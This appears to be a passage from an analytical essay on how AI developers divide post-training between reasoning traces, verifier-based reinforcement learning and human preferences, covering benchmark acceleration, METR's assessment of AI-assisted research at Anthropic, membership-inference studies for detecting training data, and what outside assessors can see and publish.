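| Problems with answers or tests | RLVR | filtering traces for SFT |
| Simulated workplaces and software tools | reinforcement learning | sampling traces for SFT |
| Solutions written by experts | SFT | reference answers for an AI judge |

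The human comparisons of MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude only tested the finished model, but someone who saw only an invoice for them could easily have mistaken them for RLHF data.

Data vendors' sales figures would also leave out the most relevant data, because a company that samples traces from its own models doesn't buy them from a vendor. Nor does it buy preferences that a model supplies, as was done for R1. A fall in orders for human comparisons would show that developers were using less human labour, but they might be doing just as much preference training as before.

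### Two speed-ups

If reasoning and reinforcement learning changed what models can do, the change should appear in their benchmark scores over time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI connects this with reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The timing is only a rough match, since April 2024 is five months before OpenAI presented o1.

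Epoch AI found that the acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers, and warned that other tasks may not have sped up as much. This suggests that the acceleration came more from training with verifiers than from training on human preferences. But preference training could also have produced large gains that the analysis missed, because few benchmarks measure them.

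In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the trend by company. The 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, with no sign of it in Anthropic's models. Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Each company sped up once, so the industry's leading edge did not double its pace twice. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's later acceleration shouldn't also mark the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, a year or so after OpenAI's.

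The evaluation group METR explains Anthropic's speed-up differently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal version of the index, which includes unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

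The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. METR accepts that causes other than AI help probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and its 80% refers to the current pace. Advances in reinforcement learning can also be a product of the research that AI helps with, so both explanations are correct if Claude writes training environments and the tests that grade them.

There are objections to each inference. Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so on nostalgebraist's account the later break must reflect a change of scale rather than first use. Against METR, *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI's own figures, in which token use by the company's researchers had risen about 900% since July while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. If AI help had doubled Anthropic's pace, one would expect a similar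 effect at a close competitor. This assumes that both companies use AI in much the same way.

Pretraining is a third possible explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, fits the data well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep. For OpenAI, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that a jump in early 2026 came from two years of delayed pretraining improvements arriving at once. Both are forum posts about a few dozen noisy data points at most, but they show that the public data are consistent with several explanations.

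More data of the same kind may not show which account is right, because a straight line is compatible with both. nostalgebraist expects a steady, faster slope after a single break. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that new ideas get harder to find, so without faster growth in compute, even keeping up a steady doubled pace would require more and more help from AI.

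Even if nostalgebraist is right, the result would show when two companies started large-scale reinforcement learning, but not whether they also fine-tuned on selected traces or did less preference training than before.

### Looking for training data in a finished model

Outsiders can also test whether a model was trained on a particular text by checking whether it assigns the text a higher probability than expected. Researchers call this membership inference. They usually measure a test's success by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen training example as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen text the model wasn't trained on. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

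In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tried 13 such tests under realistic conditions. They repeated a full sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, with 2.15 million examples for SFT alone. At each stage they held back 250 examples from each of four kinds of task, so they knew what the model had seen. The best method, Min-K%++, scores a text by the tokens the model rated least likely, after adjusting for how predictable each position was. Its average AUC was 0.558, and it caught 12% of training examples when the threshold allowed 5% false alarms.

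Results differ greatly between stages, which the average does not show. The last column of the table gives results for Min-K%, a simpler version of the method, when the tester also has the checkpoint from just before the stage and subtracts its score.

| Training stage | AUC, Min-K%++ | Examples caught at 5% false alarms | AUC, Min-K% with the earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.66 | 25% | 0.80 |
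| DPO | 0.52 | 6% | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 |

SFT raises the probability of an exact text, which leaves a detectable signal. DPO only has to separate two responses, and in reinforcement learning the model writes its own text, so there is no fixed text to look for. In a smaller experiment, the signal from SFT was still detectable after DPO and reinforcement learning, with the AUC falling only from 0.857 to 0.844.

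Because of this difference, an auditor could find signs of SFT data in a model and none of preference data, even if its developer had used both heavily. With current methods, finding no signal from DPO or reinforcement learning is almost no evidence that traces have replaced preferences.

A positive result can also mislead. Suppose 1% of the traces an auditor checks were in the SFT data, and the test catches 25% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only about 5% of the flagged traces would have been in the data. A poor comparison set makes the problem worse. When Zhang and colleagues compared mathematics examples with general questions, a common test gave an AUC of 0.949 even though the model had trained on neither set, because the test was detecting the difference in subject.

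Small training sets are easier to detect. A test based on the model's uncertainty had an AUC of 0.922 with 10,000 SFT examples and 0.517 with a million. It might therefore be fairly easy to recognise sets like the 1,000 traces used to train s1, but hard to recognise the huge mixtures used to train leading models. But the SFT examples in this benchmark were mostly direct answers, so the results may differ for long reasoning traces.

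### One document or a whole collection

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment on a smaller model, with more encouraging results for whole collections. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2 1B in its original order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with new documents. To choose these, they matched candidate documents of similar length and difficulty into 7,814 pairs and flipped a coin to select one from each pair. The Allen Institute had released a model trained on the same sequence without the replacements, so the researchers could compare the two models to see what effect the new documents had.

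For a document $d$, they measured the gain

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treated}}(d) - L_{\text{control}}(d)$$

where $L$ is the average log-probability per token. In the main group of documents, which the model saw once, the gain was 0.0221 higher for the included member of a pair than for its partner. That makes each token about 2% more likely. The effect is real on average but tiny for any one document. Even with the ideal control model, the basic test caught only 3.8% of included documents at 1% false alarms, and an improved one 8.8%.

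Pooling documents helps because random differences between them cancel out. With the control model, 13 pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. No real auditor would have that model, but the same test took only 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order. It took 87 with the published checkpoint from before mid-training. About 89% of the average effect remained after SFT, DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning.

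A company that suspects an open-weight rival of copying its traces could use this design to compare traces it sent to suspicious accounts with similar traces that never left its servers. The figures might change for long traces or bigger models, but the approach could work with a few dozen or a few hundred examples.

The same test is much less useful for investigating the developers that disclose least, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It requires the probability of every token in a given text, which an outsider can get from open weights but not from a service that returns only written answers. It also requires a reference model close to the target.

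Identifying the teacher is a separate problem, and neither study provides an error rate for it. Banaei and colleagues found an effect that could mislead an auditor. arXiv papers that they never inserted still became about 4% more likely per token, probably because the model had trained on many other arXiv papers. Similarly, a student model might assign higher probability to all of its teacher's writing, including traces it never trained on. This could help identify the teacher, but training on web pages full of the teacher's answers could equally produce the same effect. On-policy distillation, which Zhang and colleagues leave for future work, would be even harder to detect because it uses no stored teacher traces.

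### What assessors see and what they can publish

METR had far better access than any of these methods provide. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, and scores for internal models.

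Mowshowitz writes that, from the released models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. The internal models that Anthropic allowed METR to plot rule that out.

Much less of the explanation reached the public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full version, notes that the missing material includes the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, the part that nostalgebraist disputes.

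Comparing the public and private versions of one document shows what a public summary can leave out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes how the two versions differed. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two.

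METR was investigating the pace of research, so its report doesn't settle how Anthropic divides post-training between preferences and reasoning traces. An assessor who investigated that question would probably face redactions too, because competitors would want the details of filters and rewards. Even full access might not settle the question. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain.

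### Which access would settle which question

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Did a model train on a particular set of traces? | token probabilities, similar traces that the developer never had, and a closely related reference model |
| Which model wrote the traces? | records of where each training example came from |
| How does a developer divide compute between trace sampling, RLVR and RLHF? | compute logs for every run, with the source of its reward |
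| How much does it still rely on human preferences? | number of comparisons, who or what made them, and which teachers or final models used them |
| What did traces add that preferences did not? | checkpoints around each stage, and the means to repeat a stage without one ingredient |
| Did reinforcement learning or AI help speed up Anthropic? | dated records of compute, training methods and research work for each model, including what METR saw |

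The question about compute may be the easiest to answer, since METR has already seen Anthropic's training compute by domain. A developer could let an assessor publish a rough range for the share of reinforcement learning that uses rewards learned from people. Outsiders would learn much more from this than from another estimate of total post-training compute, and rivals would get little help in building a better filter.

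Logs can't show how much the traces add, because a training stage may use half the compute and contribute very little. An assessor would have to train models with and without the traces, which is how the Allen Institute tested DPO on Olmo 3. For a leading model, this would require the developer's permission and a lot of its compute.
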